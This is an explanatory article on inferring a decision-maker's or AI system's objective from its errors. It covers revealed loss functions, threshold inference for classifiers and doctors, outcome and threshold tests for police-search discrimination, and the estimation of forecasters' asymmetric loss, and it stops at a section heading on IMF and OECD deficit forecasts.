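# Inferring an AI System's Objective from Its Errors

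## What does it mean to infer an objective from errors?

Inferring an objective from errors means looking at the mistakes a decision-maker makes and asking which penalties would make those mistakes worth risking. Economists have asked this about consumers and forecasters, control engineers about human operators, and computer scientists about software agents. The question matters in practice for AI systems because the formula that developers choose for a system to minimize in training does not settle how the finished system behaves when the right answer is unclear.

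Suppose two programs read the same 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia. Each program gets 950 right.

| | Missed pneumonia | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if every error costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 99 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 40 | 10 | 95% | 50 | 3,970 |
| Classifier B | 10 | 40 | 95% | 50 | 1,030 |

The two classifiers differ in the kinds of mistakes they make, but not in accuracy. Classifier B behaves as if missing a case of pneumonia were much worse than raising a false alarm, while classifier A behaves as if avoiding false alarms mattered more. This is the natural interpretation and may be correct, but it depends on assumptions that are not in the table.

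A false positive is a yes when the truth is no, here an alarm over a healthy lung. A false negative is a no when the truth is yes. A loss function is a rule that assigns a penalty to each combination of a system's output and the truth. For a yes-or-no system, it consists of four numbers, one for each way of being right or wrong. For a system that outputs a quantity, it is a formula such as the squared error (a − y)², where a is the prediction and y is the outcome. With squared error, one error of size 4 adds as much to the total penalty as sixteen errors of size 1. An asymmetric loss assigns different penalties to errors of equal size but opposite direction. Researchers who study agents (programs that take a series of actions) usually speak of a reward function, which assigns a value to the agent's states or actions. An agent is supposed to maximize reward, while a classifier is supposed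 to minimize loss.

The 99-to-1 ratio in the table comes from *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to illustrate a medical ethic that prefers overdiagnosis to a missed case. Under that ratio, classifier B is clearly better. If false alarms are instead weighted five times as heavily as misses, the totals become 90 for A and 210 for B, so A is better. An observer who sees only the errors can work backwards, asking which weights would make each classifier's behaviour the best available. The result is a revealed loss function, which is a loss function estimated from decisions on the assumption that they minimized it.

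### Why only uncertain cases are informative

The posterior probability is the probability that a statement is true given the information available in the case. Say the posterior probability of pneumonia for an X-ray is 10 percent. If a miss and a false alarm each have a loss of 1, staying silent has an expected loss of 0.1 and raising the alarm has an expected loss of 0.9, so silence is better. If a miss has a loss of 99 instead, silence has an expected loss of 9.9 and the alarm still 0.9, so the alarm is better. Because the two loss functions lead to different decisions on this X-ray, an observer can infer from the decision which of them fits.

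The best decision under both loss functions is to raise the alarm if the posterior is 99.9 percent and to stay silent if it is 0.1 percent. Decisions on such X-rays therefore provide no information about which loss function is at work.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved this formally in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. Their example is an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who may carry a dangerous disease. No official would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, so an observer learns nothing from that decision about how the official weighs public health against freedom of movement. Reasonable officials will differ over a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, so an observer can learn something from that decision. Formally, a decision problem has no uncertainty when the posterior probability is always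 exactly 0 or 1. The paper proves that in this case no number of observed decisions can identify the loss function, even if the observer knows that correct answers always have lower loss than wrong ones. With enough uncertainty, an observer can identify it by finding the probability at which decisions switch from no to yes. The result is surprising, as they say, because earlier researchers had expected the decision-maker's uncertainty to make the inference harder.

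An error here is a mismatch between a decision and the truth as it later came out, and it need not be a lapse. Under the 99-to-1 loss, nine out of ten alarms on X-rays with a 10 percent posterior will be false, yet every one of them was the right decision. But if a classifier makes a mistake on an obvious case, such as raising no alarm on an X-ray that plainly shows pneumonia, hardly any sensible loss function accounts for it, and an observer should start looking for a fault.

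### Where the idea comes from

The idea's oldest root is in economics, where Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the aim was to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Classical revealed preference does not require mistakes, since the consumer just picks a basket of goods. To extend it to imperfect learners, *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) uses a richer kind of data, developed by economists in the 2010s, that records both what was true in each case and what the decision-maker chose. Psychologists need some effort to collect such data, but a machine-learning test set with its predictions and correct labels is already in that form.

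Control engineers came to this question from a different problem. In the early 1960s they could compute the best way to steer a system once someone had specified an index of performance, but nobody was sure which index to use. Designers tried one after another until the resulting behaviour looked good. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) followed the mathematician Rudolf Kalman in reversing the problem, starting from a given way of controlling the system and asking which index it optimizes. They wanted to apply this to people operating machines, but their data were inconclusive. They also warned that if any index is allowed, any control system can count as optimal, including an unstable one that moves away from its target, so they considered only a narrow family of indices. Inverse reinforcement learning, which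 estimates an agent's reward function from its behaviour, descends from this work and still faces the same difficulty.

The link between costs and errors in a particular direction comes from forecasting. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted in 2001), Granger objected to the common practice of judging forecasts by squared error, because overestimates and underestimates rarely cost the same in economics and management. A shop that loses more from empty shelves than from surplus stock should forecast demand on the high side. Granger proposed adding a constant bias to the forecast and showed that, under fairly general conditions, the bias can be zero when the costs are symmetric. Anyone who finds a steady bias in a record of forecasts can try to reverse this reasoning and infer the costs, though a forecaster with a faulty model may produce the same bias.

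### Training objective, effective objective, operator's objective

"The objective" of an AI system can mean three things. The training objective is the loss or reward that developers used to train the system. The effective objective is the loss or reward that best explains what the trained system does, whether or not anyone specified it. The operator's objective is what the people or organisation running the system want from it.

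All three differ in the case of CheXNeXt, a neural network that looks for diseases in chest X-rays. Caplin, Martin and Marx report that its developers gave X-rays with pneumonia a weight of about 0.99 in the training loss and the rest a weight of about 0.01. Only about 1.3 percent of the X-rays carry a pneumonia label, and developers often raise the weight of a rare class so that the common one does not dominate training. The weights reflect this imbalance in the data, though they could be mistaken for a moral judgement about missed diagnoses. A hospital running the network might think a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, or two hundred times. Someone who recovered the 99-to-1 weighting perfectly from the network's behaviour would learn the training objective but nothing about what the hospital wants.

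The effective objective can differ again. Autor and colleagues trained a similar network in two ways. They trained one version with the 99-to-1 weighting throughout, and the other with an ordinary unweighted loss, then adjusted the second version's predictions with a formula that applies the same weighting. They scored both on new X-rays by the weighted loss, which the first version had been trained to minimize. Over five runs, the first version's loss averaged 0.805 and the second's 0.749, about 7 percent lower. The second approach also did better on average for three other chest X-ray findings, including an enlarged heart, and for two collections of everyday images, although the gain for one of the X-ray findings was only 1.4 percent.

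Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that a single loss function governs both what the network learns and how it chooses an answer given what it has learned. A heavy weight on pneumonia gives the right incentive for choosing, since it pushes the output upwards in doubtful cases. But once the best output is a high pneumonia score for all but the least suspicious images, distinguishing more finely among the high-scoring images barely changes the loss, so training gives the network little incentive to learn to do it.

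Caplin and colleagues describe the same kind of discrepancy in terms of objectives. The scores in their experiment were close to optimal for the weighted loss, given what the network had learned. But the learning itself was not optimal, because networks trained with less weight on pneumonia could always have achieved a lower loss. The researchers could describe the network as an optimizer only by adding to the training loss an unobserved "pseudo-cost" of learning that nobody had written into the program.

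They stress that such a description is an "as if" model. The system behaves like an optimizer with a certain cost function, but this doesn't show how it works internally. TurnTrout, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes a related point about language. A loss function is a computation that changes a network during training. Saying that it "represents" a goal, or that the trained system wants low loss, is a further claim that needs its own evidence. It is therefore possible to infer an effective objective from the errors of a system that contains no goal.

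### The argument against assuming that training succeeds

It would save a great deal of trouble if the training objective and the effective objective were always the same, for then an observer could simply read the training code. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, name this belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it is almost surely false for any realistic system. They compare the trained model with the best conceivable one, measuring both by the training objective over all the cases the model might meet in use, and split the shortfall into parts:

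shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot express every function, so it may not be able to express the ideal one. Estimation error arises because developers have a finite and often skewed sample of cases rather than the full range. Optimization error arises because the search for good settings stops, sometimes on purpose, before it finds the best ones. The assumption holds only if the shortfall is exactly zero.

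The optimization term can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three terms can be. This happens when stopping the search early improves performance on new cases, as it often does. Their conclusion still holds, because the total is zero only for a model that no other could outperform.

Estimation error matters most for inferring objectives from behaviour, because a finite sample changes the model's target, while the other two kinds of error leave the model short of it. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognize insects from photographs taken in nature. Nearly all the insects sit on foliage, so the training data don't distinguish a rule that detects insects from one that detects foliage. A model that learns the foliage rule does well in training but fails when an insect appears against an unusual background.

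The argument establishes less than its wording may suggest. A model that falls slightly short of the optimum violates the assumption, as does one that ignores its training objective, and the proof does not give the size of the gap. Autor and colleagues measured a gap of at least several percent for the pneumonia network, which is enough to refute the assumption but far too small to make the training objective useless as a first guess. Maier and colleagues themselves go further. They add a separate problem, that the training objective is only a stand-in for what the developer intended, and conclude that hard optimization of general-purpose systems could bring the two into conflict and end in a loss of control. That step relies on mathematical results proved for particular families of probability distributions, and they concede that nobody can determine in advance which case applies to a real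 system.

### Three sources of an error

An error can come from a system's objective, the information it receives, or its ability to use that information. Classifier A's 40 missed cases could have any of these causes, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Its effective objective may penalize false alarms heavily. The missed cases may have been visible only from the side, when the classifier received only frontal images. Or the signs may have been in the images, but the network was too crude to detect them.

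An observer can easily infer the wrong objective from errors, as a study of radiologists shows. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, David Chan and Matthew Gentzkow analysed 4.67 million chest X-rays from the emergency rooms of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where chance determines which radiologist reads which image. Some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia far more often than others, and those with the highest diagnosis rates also missed the most cases. Greater worry about missing pneumonia is the obvious explanation for a high diagnosis rate, but it can't be the only difference between the radiologists, because then those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer cases.

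Differences in skill can explain why radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often also miss more cases. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) fits the data with a model in which radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The less skilled ones sensibly compensate by diagnosing pneumonia on weaker evidence, but they still miss more cases. Variation in skill can explain 39 percent of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

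The same problem arises when the goal is to find faulty judgement rather than infer an objective. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that systematic mistakes by doctors, judges and managers are hard to establish because researchers know neither their preferences nor their information. A judge who seems to misjudge risk may have different priorities, or may have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

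Every method therefore has to fix some of the unknowns to solve for the rest. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows how likely each answer was to be correct given the evidence, and solve for the loss function. Caplin and colleagues set the loss function themselves and solve for what was hard for the network to learn. Chan and colleagues use the random assignment of patients to estimate the loss function and skill together. Each approach also needs a decision model, which is an assumption about how the decision-maker turns its objective and beliefs into actions, including how it errs. To attribute the difference between classifiers A and B to their objectives, an observer needs to know how well each program could distinguish a diseased lung from a healthy one, in addition to the 50 errors on each side.

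## How do yes-or-no decisions reveal the relative cost of two kinds of mistake?

A yes-or-no system's decisions can reveal only one number about its loss function, the posterior probability at which its answers switch from no to yes. An observer who knows the posterior in each case can find that switch and calculate how heavily the system weighs one kind of mistake against the other. This method, called inverse decision theory, was introduced in the mid-2000s by Kalatu Davies, Richard Swartz and their colleagues for doctors who choose treatments after a few simple tests. Laidlaw and Russell later worked out when it succeeds and how many decisions it requires.

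### Four costs reduce to one number

Suppose a hospital attaches these four costs to a system that raises alarms for pneumonia:

| | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| System stays silent | 0 | 14 |
| System raises the alarm | 3 | 2 |

The 2 is the cost of treating a patient who is ill. The hospital bears at least that cost for every ill patient, whatever the system does, so a miss adds 12 rather than 14. A false alarm adds 3. Only these two added costs affect the decision, and multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change it, so the hospital can rescale them to sum to 1. This gives 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss.

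Laidlaw and Russell prove that the same reduction works for any table in which right answers cost less than wrong ones. Write each cost as C with two subscripts, the decision first and the truth second, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The rescaled cost of a false positive is then

c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ − C₀₀ + C₀₁ − C₁₁)

and the cost of a false negative is 1 − c. The expected loss of any decision rule under the original table equals a fixed multiple of its expected loss under the reduced table, plus a fixed amount. Both tables therefore rank all decision rules in the same order.

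The reduction also means that an observer can learn only the relative weight of the two mistakes, not how high the stakes are. If c = 0.2, a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, but the decisions would be the same whether a miss cost $4 and a false alarm $1, or a miss cost $4 million and a false alarm $1 million.

### The threshold equals the cost of a false positive

Let q be the posterior probability that the right answer is yes. Saying yes is wrong with probability 1 − q and then costs c, so its expected loss is c(1 − q). Saying no is wrong with probability q and then costs 1 − c, so its expected loss is (1 − c)q. Yes is at least as good as no when

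c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q

The term cq cancels from both sides, leaving q ≥ c, so the best rule is to say yes whenever the posterior is at least c. A miss then counts (1 − c)/c times as much as a false alarm. At a threshold of 50 percent, the two mistakes count equally. At 10 percent, a miss counts 9 times as much as a false alarm, and at 1 percent it counts 99 times as much, which is the weighting used for pneumonia.

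Suppose a system flags a case with a posterior of 25 percent but doesn't flag one at 15 percent. Its c must lie between 0.15 and 0.25, so it behaves as if a miss were between 3 and 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A case at 20 percent would narrow that range to between 4 and 5.7 if the system flags it, or between 3 and 4 if it doesn't.

Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, derive the same rule for an economic forecaster who predicts whether an event will happen. They add that no one can recover more than the cutoff from such forecasts. (Their printed formula for the cutoff inverts the cost ratio, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Preferences are harder to identify from forecasts of quantities, such as next year's inflation.

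All this assumes that the observer knows q, and Laidlaw and Russell concede that this is rarely true in practice. An observer can at least ask a language model for its estimate. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave several models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to need emergency care. They asked for a recommendation in a separate query, then calculated the cost ratio that best explained the recommendations given the stated probabilities. Without any instruction about priorities, the models behaved as if a missed emergency were worse than an unnecessary referral, but how much worse depended on the model and on how much reasoning it did before answering. The procedure needs no access to a model's internals, but it assumes that the model bases its recommendation on the probability it states.

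### Why error counts mislead

Without the posteriors, how often a system makes each kind of mistake doesn't reveal their relative cost, even with unlimited data. For example, a system with c = 0.2 might face two populations of 1,000 cases, in which every case has a posterior of either 30 percent or 10 percent. The system flags all the cases at 30 percent and none at 10 percent.

| | Cases at 30% (flagged) | Cases at 10% (not flagged) | False positives | False negatives |
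|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 900 | 100 | 630 | 10 |
| Second population | 100 | 900 | 70 | 90 |

The system, its threshold and its loss function are the same in both populations, and a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm. The first population produces 63 false positives for every false negative, which looks as if the loss function penalizes misses extremely heavily. In the second, false negatives outnumber false positives, which looks as if it penalizes false alarms slightly more than misses. The error counts differ because the loss function determines only where the threshold is, while the counts also depend on how many cases fall on each side of the threshold and how far they are from it.

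### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

Researchers who study discrimination ran into this problem decades ago. A police officer who stops a driver makes a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty about whether to search, and researchers want to know whether officers apply a lower threshold of suspicion to some groups. Comparing search rates (the benchmark test) can't settle this, because the groups may differ in how often they carry contraband. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the success rates of searches instead, which is called the outcome test. If searches of minority drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching minority drivers on weaker evidence.

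Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example of how the outcome test fails. Suppose each white driver has either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver has either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75 percent of the time and searches of black drivers 50 percent of the time, so the outcome test indicates discrimination where there is none. The success rate is an average over everyone the officers search, while the threshold concerns only the marginal driver, whom they barely decide to search. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

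Combining the two tests can still give the wrong answer. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71 percent of one group and 64 percent of another, with success rates of 39 and 44 percent. In both situations, both tests suggest that officers hold the first group to a lower threshold. This is true in the first situation, where the thresholds are 30 percent for the first group and 35 percent for the second. In the second situation, the first group's threshold is still 30 percent but the second group's is 25 percent, so the tests point to the wrong group. Guilty and innocent members of the second group are easier to tell apart in this situation, which lowers the group's search rate and raises its success rate.

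Their remedy, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk in each group together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

| Drivers | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

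Searches of white and black drivers have similar success rates, but the estimated threshold for black drivers is less than half as high. In Raleigh, the outcome test suggests a higher threshold for black drivers, since searches of them succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 percent against 13). The threshold test still puts the threshold for black drivers lower, at 6 percent against 9. Simoiu and colleagues plausibly attribute this disagreement to searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, which were three times as common in stops of black drivers as in stops of white drivers. Such searches usually succeed more often than others, so they can raise the average success rate without changing the threshold.

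However, the estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions. Each combination of a group and a department has three unknowns (the threshold, the average risk and the spread of risk) but only two observed rates. To estimate all three, Simoiu and colleagues assume that risk varies across groups and departments in a regular way. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) objects that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't identify them. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) objects that few people outside statistics could carry out the test properly.

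Gaebler and Goel return to the two simple tests and accept a finding only when both agree. They prove that such a finding is correct if one group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. For example, suppose police search one group of drivers more often than others and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. If the group is less risky, officers applying an equal or higher threshold to it would search it no more often than other drivers. If it is riskier, an equal or higher threshold would give a success rate at least as high. Both cases contradict the observed rates, so the group's threshold must be lower.

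The condition on risk fails when one group is much easier to judge than the other, as in the misleading example Simoiu and colleagues constructed. But it held approximately in the data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions that Gaebler and Goel examined. In simulations from those data, the combined test was nearly always right when it gave a definite answer. In their 2024 preprint, Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies and found discrimination in searches of black people by 33 agencies and of Hispanic people by 32. The ordinary outcome test would have found discrimination against white people, relative to black people, in about a third of the agencies.

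This is good evidence of which threshold is higher, but the test doesn't estimate the thresholds themselves, so it gives no cost ratio. Thresholds can also differ when costs don't. Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that applies the same cutoff to every applicant's estimated chance of repayment but underestimates that chance for one group. Members of that group need a higher true chance of repayment to get a loan, even though the bank's loss function treats everyone alike.

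### Testing fairness with a separate loss for each group

When the observer knows the posteriors, infra-marginality is no longer a problem. Laidlaw and Russell let the loss function depend on a group attribute and estimate c separately from each group's decisions. They mention an emergency doctor who may use different loss functions for insured and uninsured patients. If the doctor treated insured patients for a heart attack when the posterior was at least 10 percent, but uninsured patients only when it was at least 30 percent, a miss would count 9 times as much as a false alarm for the insured and only 2.3 times as much for the uninsured.

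Laidlaw and Russell connect this to a standard fairness criterion, group calibration. It requires that the decisions come from applying a single threshold to some score, and that among people with the same score, group membership gives no further information about the truth. The decisions satisfy the criterion if c is the same in every group, but violate it if c differs between two groups and some cases have posteriors between the two values. Laidlaw and Russell suggest that their method may often be preferable to the threshold test because it has accuracy guarantees. Those guarantees assume accurate posteriors for each group, which researchers working with police records don't have.

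### How many decisions are enough

The number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many cases fall near the threshold. Let ε be the precision the observer wants for c, and δ the acceptable risk of missing it. Let p be the density of cases near the threshold, meaning that a share of at least pε of all cases have posteriors within ε above c, and another such share within ε below it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that

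m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions are enough. For a precision of 0.02, a density of 0.5 and 95 percent confidence, this is ln(40)/0.01, or 369 decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell give the proof in an appendix. If the observer sees a yes on a case less than ε above the threshold and a no on a case less than ε below it, any estimate that fits both must be within ε of c. In the example, each of these two ranges, one just above the threshold and one just below, contains at least 1 percent of all cases. The chance that 369 random cases all fall outside a given range is at most 0.99³⁶⁹, or about 2.5 percent, so the chance of missing at least one of the two ranges is at most 5 percent.

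Doubling the precision takes only twice as many decisions, whereas estimating an average twice as precisely takes four times as many observations. The method needs so few decisions because the switch from no to yes is perfectly sharp. Laidlaw and Russell also show that no method could do much better in general. With the numbers above, some problems need more than 28 decisions whatever the method.

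The figure of 369 decisions is optimistic for real systems. Most people in screening programmes are very probably healthy, and few cases may fall near the threshold. If the density of cases there is 0.05, 3,689 decisions are needed. A low threshold also turns a small error in c into a large error in the cost ratio. If c is 0.2, a precision of 0.02 puts the ratio between about 3.5 and 4.6, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If c is 0.03, the same precision puts it anywhere between 19 and 99.

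The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker always follows its threshold. If a system answers no once at 60 percent but otherwise answers yes above 20 percent, no threshold fits all its decisions, and the observer needs an explicit model of how the system errs.

An observer who can choose the cases needs far fewer of them. The observer could locate a perfectly sharp threshold to within 0.02 after five decisions by always presenting a case in the middle of the remaining interval. Choosing the cases is seldom possible with judges or doctors, but much easier with software.

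### What certainty and gaps conceal

When every posterior is 0 or 1, decisions carry no information about the loss function. The theorem reflects this, since the density near the threshold is then zero. Suppose one system has c = 0.4 and another has c = 0.6. On such cases, any method of estimating c will be off by 0.1 or more at least half the time for at least one of the two systems.

A gap in the posteriors has a similar but milder effect. In the two populations of 1,000 cases, every posterior was either 10 or 30 percent, so any c above 0.1 and up to 0.3 would have led to the same decisions. Even an observer who knew the posteriors exactly could conclude only that a miss counts between 2.3 and 9 times as much as a false alarm. More cases with the same two posteriors wouldn't narrow that range.

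Lieli and Stinchcombe point out that an observer needs cases arbitrarily close to the cutoff on both sides to determine c exactly. But to decide between two specific loss functions, the observer needs only one case with a posterior between their cutoffs. For example, the network trained with a 99-to-1 weighting on pneumonia has a threshold of 1 percent if its effective objective matches that weighting, and about 9 percent if it matches a hospital's view that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Its decision on an X-ray with a posterior of 5 percent would rule out one of these objectives.

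### When the decision-maker ignores evidence

Laidlaw and Russell relax the earlier assumption that the decision-maker makes the best possible use of the evidence. They restrict it to a limited set of rules, from which it still picks the best one for its loss function. Their example is a doctor in a hectic emergency room who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate.

An observer who knows about the restriction can correct for it. The doctor still compares the probability of a heart attack with c, but that probability is based on blood pressure and heart rate alone. Suppose these two readings put a patient's risk at 15 percent, while an electrocardiogram that the doctor ignored would have raised it to 60 percent. A doctor with c = 0.2 sends the patient home. An observer who assumes that the doctor used the electrocardiogram will wrongly conclude that c is above 0.6, which would mean that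 the doctor minds a false alarm more than a miss. If the observer uses the 15 percent instead, the conclusion is that c is above 0.15, which is correct. The sample-size theorem still holds when the observer uses the right probabilities. Its main technical requirement is that raising c can only turn yes into no, and rules that ignore some of the evidence satisfy it.

If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores, they have to infer that from the decisions too. This is sometimes possible, but the number of decisions needed can now grow with the square of the precision, so halving the error may take four times as many. The number also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be using. If the doctor relies on only a few of many available measurements, this growth is manageable, because the number of decisions needed rises only with the logarithm of the total number of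 measurements.

The guarantee requires a further condition, and Laidlaw and Russell show with an example that it can't be dropped. Two measurements in the example are always either both positive or both negative. One decision-maker looks only at the first measurement and has c = 0.4, which means it treats a miss as 1.5 times as costly as a false alarm. Another looks only at the second measurement and has c = 0.6, so the reverse is true for it. For both, the best rule is to say yes when the measurement is positive, so they make the same decision in every case. An observer couldn't tell which of them they were watching from any amount of data of this kind.

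Laidlaw and Russell prove that c can be unrecoverable, even from unlimited data, if we assume only that the decision-maker is close to optimal and don't specify how it falls short. When few cases lie between two thresholds, using the wrong one adds very little loss, so a decision-maker at either threshold is close to optimal for both loss functions. For inferring an objective, knowing the form of a decision-maker's limitations is more useful than knowing that they are small.

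### When the observer has less information than the system

Often the decision-maker has more information than the observer. Lieli and Stinchcombe show that the observer can still narrow c down to a range. Suppose the observer can sort the cases into categories, and knows for each category the share p of cases where the truth is yes and the share Q where the system says yes. Then

(p − Q)/(1 − Q) ≤ c ≤ p/Q

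The upper bound holds because every case with a yes has a posterior of at least c. These cases alone contribute at least Qc to p, the overall share of actual positives, so Qc can't exceed p. The lower bound comes from the cases with a no, whose posteriors are all below c. Even if every yes were correct, p could be no larger than Q + (1 − Q)c.

Suppose the observer knows only which ward each patient is on. On one ward, 10 percent of patients have a disease and the system flags 40 percent, so c is at most 0.25. On another, 30 percent have it and the system flags 15 percent, so c is at least 0.176. If the same loss function applies on both wards, a miss counts between 3 and 4.7 times as much as a false alarm. The method works best when the share of cases where the system says yes is much higher or lower than the share where yes is correct. If the two shares are equal in every category, the bounds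 on c are 0 and 1, so the observer learns nothing.

A labelled test set gives tighter bounds because the observer also knows how many of the yes and no answers were right. Classifier A missed 40 of 100 cases of pneumonia and raised 10 false alarms, so 60 of its 70 alarms were correct. If it applied a threshold to accurate posteriors, those posteriors averaged 86 percent for the alarms and 4.3 percent for the 930 X-rays it did not flag. Its threshold c must lie between these averages, so a miss could count for anything from a sixth of a false alarm to 22 times as much. For classifier B, with 10 misses and 40 false alarms, the same calculation gives a range from 0.44 to 86 times. The counts therefore don't establish the natural interpretation, that B gives misses more weight than A does. They are equally compatible with A behaving as if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and B as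 if the two were equally bad.

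## How have economists recovered the loss functions of central banks and forecasters?

A forecaster may bias its forecasts deliberately if errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, as Granger argued. Suppose a central bank's inflation forecasts are half a percentage point too high on average. Economists long considered such a bias irrational, because the staff could apparently improve the forecasts by subtracting half a point, and a bias that lasts for years looks like a failure to learn from past errors. But if forecasting too low is worse for the bank than forecasting too high, subtracting half a point would raise its average loss.

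The standard tests of rationality check that a forecaster's errors average zero and that nothing the forecaster knew at the time predicts them. An optimal forecast has both properties under squared error, but it need not under other losses. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) therefore point out in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* that a forecaster who fails the tests may have wasted information or may have been minimizing some other loss. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that even small asymmetries in the loss function are enough to make the standard tests unreliable.

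Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer assume that the forecaster was rational, meaning that the forecasts minimized expected loss given the information used, and infer which loss function would make that true. The usual procedure is to fix a loss function and test whether the forecaster was rational. Most later work on central banks builds on the published version of their method, *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005).

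### A loss function with one unknown

Let the error e be the outcome minus the forecast, so that a positive error is an under-prediction. Elliott and colleagues consider losses of the form

L(e) = [α + (1 − 2α)·1(e < 0)]·|e|^p

where 1(e < 0) equals 1 for a negative error and 0 otherwise. An under-prediction of size |e| then costs α|e|^p, and an over-prediction of the same size costs (1 − α)|e|^p. The ratio of the two is α/(1 − α). The observer chooses p in advance, usually 1 or 2, and estimates α from the errors. With p = 2 and α = 0.5, the formula is ordinary squared error, apart from a constant factor.

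The simplest case is p = 1. Suppose the forecaster raises the forecast by a tiny amount d. Every under-prediction shrinks by d, which saves αd, and every over-prediction grows by d, which costs (1 − α)d. At the best forecast the expected saving and the expected cost must balance:

α × (probability of a positive error) = (1 − α) × (probability of a negative error)

The two probabilities sum to 1, so the probability of a negative error equals α. An observer can therefore estimate α as the share of errors that are negative. If 20 of 25 errors are positive and 5 are negative, α is 0.2, and the loss from an over-prediction is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times the loss from an under-prediction of the same size. If the forecasts are of a budget deficit, the forecaster behaves as if overstating the deficit were four times as bad as understating it.

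Counting errors was misleading for yes-or-no decisions because few cases were marginal. Every case is marginal when someone forecasts a quantity, because they always choose the number at which the risks of guessing too high and too low balance.

However, the count reveals α only if p = 1. With p = 2, large errors matter more, and α becomes the share of the total absolute error that comes from over-predictions. Suppose the 20 under-predictions averaged half a point and the 5 over-predictions averaged 2 points. Each group then adds up to 10 points, so α is 0.5 and the loss is symmetric. The same 25 errors therefore imply that the loss weights over-predictions four times as heavily as under-predictions if p = 1, but equally if p = 2. Even if p and α were known, loss functions outside this family could fit the same forecasts.

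### Testing whether any α fits

With nothing but a constant bias to explain, some α always fits, so no forecaster could fail the test. To make failure possible, Elliott and colleagues use the fact that a rational forecaster balances the two risks whatever the circumstances. For any variable v that the forecaster knew when making the forecast, the following condition must hold on average:

E[v·(1(e < 0) − α)·|e|^(p−1)] = 0

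Economists call such a variable an instrument. Setting v = 1 gives the calculation above, and each further instrument gives its own estimate of α. The estimator combines them, with more weight on the more precise ones:

α̂ = (h′S⁻¹g) / (h′S⁻¹h)

Here h is the average of v|e|^(p−1) over the sample for each instrument, g is the same average taken over the negative errors only (but still divided by the full number of forecasts), and S is the estimated covariance matrix of the conditions. The J-statistic measures how far the instruments disagree. With T forecasts it is

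J = T·(g − α̂h)′S⁻¹(g − α̂h)

If the forecaster is rational and the loss belongs to the chosen family, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of instruments minus one.

Suppose that 10 of the 25 forecasts in the earlier example, with p = 1, followed a recession. If 2 of those 10 errors and 3 of the other 15 are negative, the share of negative errors is 20 percent in both groups and J is zero. If instead all 5 negative errors came after recessions, the shares are 50 percent and zero. The combined estimate of α is still 0.2, but J is about 9.4 (using the variance that a common α of 0.2 implies), well above the 5 percent critical value of 3.84. No single α accounts for both groups, because the forecaster could have lowered the loss by forecasting differently after recessions.

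The observer doesn't need to know how the forecaster arrived at the numbers. Elliott and colleagues prove that if a forecaster uses a linear model and chooses its coefficients to minimize the loss, each set of coefficients corresponds to exactly one α, even if the model leaves out something relevant. But the instruments have to be variables the forecaster had when making the forecast, such as past forecast errors. Including a statistic that came out a month later could make a rational forecaster look irrational.

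Researchers are still studying how to choose the instruments. Using many distorts the J-test in small samples, but using few may leave out information that the forecaster neglected. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, Lee and Wang (2023, revised August 2025) adapt the method to a long list of candidate instruments. Their procedure selects the relevant ones and discards those that appear invalid.

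### Deficit forecasts by the IMF and the OECD

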